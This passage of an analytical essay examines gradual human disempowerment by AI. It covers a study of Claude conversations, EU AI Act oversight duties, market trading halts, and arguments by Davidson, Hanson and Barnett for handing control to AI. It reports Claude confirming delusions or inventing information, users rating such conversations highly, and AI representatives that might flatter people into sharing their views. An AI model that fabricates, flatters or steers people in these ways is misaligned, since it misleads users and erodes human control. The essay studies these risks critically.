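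Researchers usually cannot see what a person values or does after a conversation, so the study mostly measured the potential for disempowerment. An AI model graded this potential in each relevant conversation as none, mild, moderate or severe. The most common severe problem was Claude confirming a delusion or making up information, which happened in about 1 in 1,300 conversations (0.076 percent). Severe cases of people handing over their moral judgements or personal decisions were rarer, but each appeared in more than 1 in 10,000 conversations.

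Moderate or severe potential appeared in about 8 percent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle and about 5 percent of those about health care, but in less than 1 percent of those about software development, which made up about 40 percent of all use.

The study also looked for signs that the harm had actually happened. In 0.048 percent of conversations, users had come to believe something false and often acted on it. In 0.018 percent, they had done something they regretted, such as sending a partner a message that Claude had written. Some of them later wrote, "It wasn't me." These figures are probably too low, because few people go back to a chatbot to tell it what they regret.

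Users rated conversations with moderate or severe potential more highly than average. A company that trained its AI on those ratings could therefore make the problem worse without meaning to. Among conversations that users had rated, the share with such potential also rose between late 2024 and late 2025, but the study could not establish whether the cause was the AI, the kind of people giving ratings or something else.

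These results provide little evidence about economic or political influence, and they cover only one company's assistant. The grading was also rough. The model's grades were within one level of a human's more than 95 percent of the time, but on a four-level scale it could still have confused mild cases with moderate ones. The study does show that some people willingly give up decisions they could easily have made themselves, so competition between firms is not the only thing that could reduce human control.

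### What the law requires of a reviewer

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires companies that supply high-risk AI systems to design them so that human overseers can understand the systems' limits, interpret and override their output, and stop them safely. Suppliers must also enable overseers to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's recommendations.

These duties were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the EU postponed them to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for systems built into products, according to the Council of the EU's *Artificial Intelligence*. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which made the change, cites delays in preparing technical standards and national supervision.

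Even when they apply, the duties will leave large gaps. They cover risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, not a gradual loss of bargaining power. The list of high-risk uses includes hiring, credit scoring and the pricing of life and health insurance, but probably not a car insurer's claims system. The law also doesn't generally require a person to check each decision. *Automation bias in the AI Act* argues that the act's focus on suppliers neglects other causes of the bias. For example, a supplier can warn the handler not to trust the system too much, but her employer decides whether she gets 12 minutes for each file or 6. The act does require employers to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, but it sets no minimum time per decision.

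EU data protection law generally gives people a right not to be subject to important decisions based solely on automated processing. In a 2023 case about SCHUFA, a German credit-scoring agency, the EU's Court of Justice held that calculating a score can itself be an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on it, even though the lender makes the final choice. A company therefore cannot be sure of avoiding the rule by adding an employee who nearly always accepts the machine's output.

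### Slowing the machines down

Regulators can also slow a whole market so that no firm loses business by being careful. On 6 May 2010 the Dow Jones index of American shares fell by nearly 1,000 points, and automated trading helped to speed up the fall. During the crash, a safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange stopped trading in a major stock index contract for five seconds. Prices soon began to recover, and the Dow regained most of its loss within minutes.

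Regulators then introduced pauses in the trading of individual shares. At first, trading in a share stopped for five minutes if its price moved by 10 percent within five minutes. Regulators also tightened an older rule that stops the entire market. In March 2020, as the pandemic spread, that rule halted American share trading four times, for 15 minutes each. Pauses can also cause problems. On 24 August 2015 there were nearly 1,300, which made it hard for traders to work out what some funds were worth.

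A firm that waits for human approval can lose money to competitors that don't. Trading halts solve this problem because they stop every trader at once. But they work only because a sudden price change is easy to detect and a short pause does little harm. A hospital cannot stop treating patients for 15 minutes, and a gradual loss of human influence might never produce a sudden change to trigger a halt.

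A trading halt does not necessarily return decisions to people. The pause in 2010 lasted five seconds, which is too short for almost anyone to study a market. It mostly gave other traders and their programs time to place new orders, so it is better evidence that rules can keep automated systems stable than that rules can keep people in charge of them.

### Whether handing over decisions is a loss

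Davidson questions the assumption that people should keep making the decisions. In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* he calls humans "selfish, close-minded, incompetent" and argues that refusing to hand control to aligned AI could be a grave mistake. Once much better AI exists, he argues, leaving important choices to people would be like letting a ten-year-old make them. On this view, people could get more of what they want by delegating more decisions to AI.

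The patient can choose another surgeon, however, and other doctors can tell her if the first one was careless. Delegation is much safer when people can judge the results and take the decision back. The insurer's directors can't easily do either if nobody there understands its prices and no one else can set them. Davidson's argument also requires strong evidence that the AI is aligned, and people would have to judge that evidence or trust other AI systems to judge it for them.

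Davidson thinks gradual disempowerment, unlike a coup, would be slow enough for people to study it and correct mistakes as it happened, with powerful AI to help them. This is a good reason not to settle every rule now. But if Kulveit and colleagues are right, people would also be losing the influence they needed to respond, so by the time the evidence was clearer, they might be less able to act on it.

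### An AI representative for everyone

Davidson suggests that many problems of oversight might disappear if everyone had an AI that represented their political interests. A citizen has no time to read a 1,000-page bill, but her AI could read it, explain how it would affect her and argue for changes. In one version, the government would give every citizen an equally capable AI representative, and these representatives would debate in a vast parliament with fixed rules. Kulveit and colleagues also recommend developing AI that can speak for people in this way.

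But companies and governments would also have AI, and could afford more of it. A customer who sues a large company today faces better-paid lawyers, but they are still human, and her own lawyer may outthink them. If AI argued the case for both sides, and the company could spend $1 million on compute while she could spend $100, her chances might be much worse. Rich people could also buy better AI representatives than poor people.

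Organisation might be a bigger problem for citizens than cost, because they want different things, whereas a company can give all its AI systems the same goal. But AI representatives could make it much easier for people with a shared interest to find each other and negotiate together. For instance, if each of an insurer's customers had one, they could threaten to leave all at once unless the insurer explained its prices.

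A government could reduce the inequality by guaranteeing everyone the same computing power and limiting what companies may use against them. That would require a government that already served its citizens. Representatives could therefore help to keep a state responsive, but they might not be able to make an unresponsive state responsive.

A representative could also change what a person wants. If it flattered her and she came to share its opinions, it could follow her wishes perfectly and still leave her with little say. The high ratings in *Who's in Charge?* suggest that she might not object. She would need both a way to compare its advice with other people's and a reason to do so.

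### Accepting a future led by machines

Some writers would accept a future led by machines rather than people. The economist Robin Hanson argues that even without AI, our descendants would come to hold values we find strange, just as many of our values would have seemed strange to our ancestors. He regards AI systems as another kind of descendant and thinks much of the fear of them is a fear of change. Matthew Barnett, a co-founder of Mechanize, a company that aims to automate work, argues that AI systems may matter morally in their own right. He favours giving them legal rights, such as the right to own property and make contracts, partly because they would then have more to gain from living peacefully with people.

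People who agree with them may accept Kulveit and colleagues' forecast but would question whether it describes a disaster. Duvenaud's estimate of the chance of doom is far lower if a world of flourishing competitors counts as a good outcome.

This view depends heavily on whether AI systems can have experiences, which nobody knows. If they cannot, a civilisation of machines could grow for millions of years without anyone in it being better off. Barnett's proposal would also let AI systems keep what they earn, which would be hard to reverse once they held much of the wealth.

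The comparison with descendants also leaves out timing and consent. Children usually take over as their parents grow old, and most parents chose to have them. AI could take over while billions of people who never agreed to it were still alive and needed food, land and a say in how they were governed. Someone could welcome machines as heirs in the distant future and still want to protect those people from losing their influence now.
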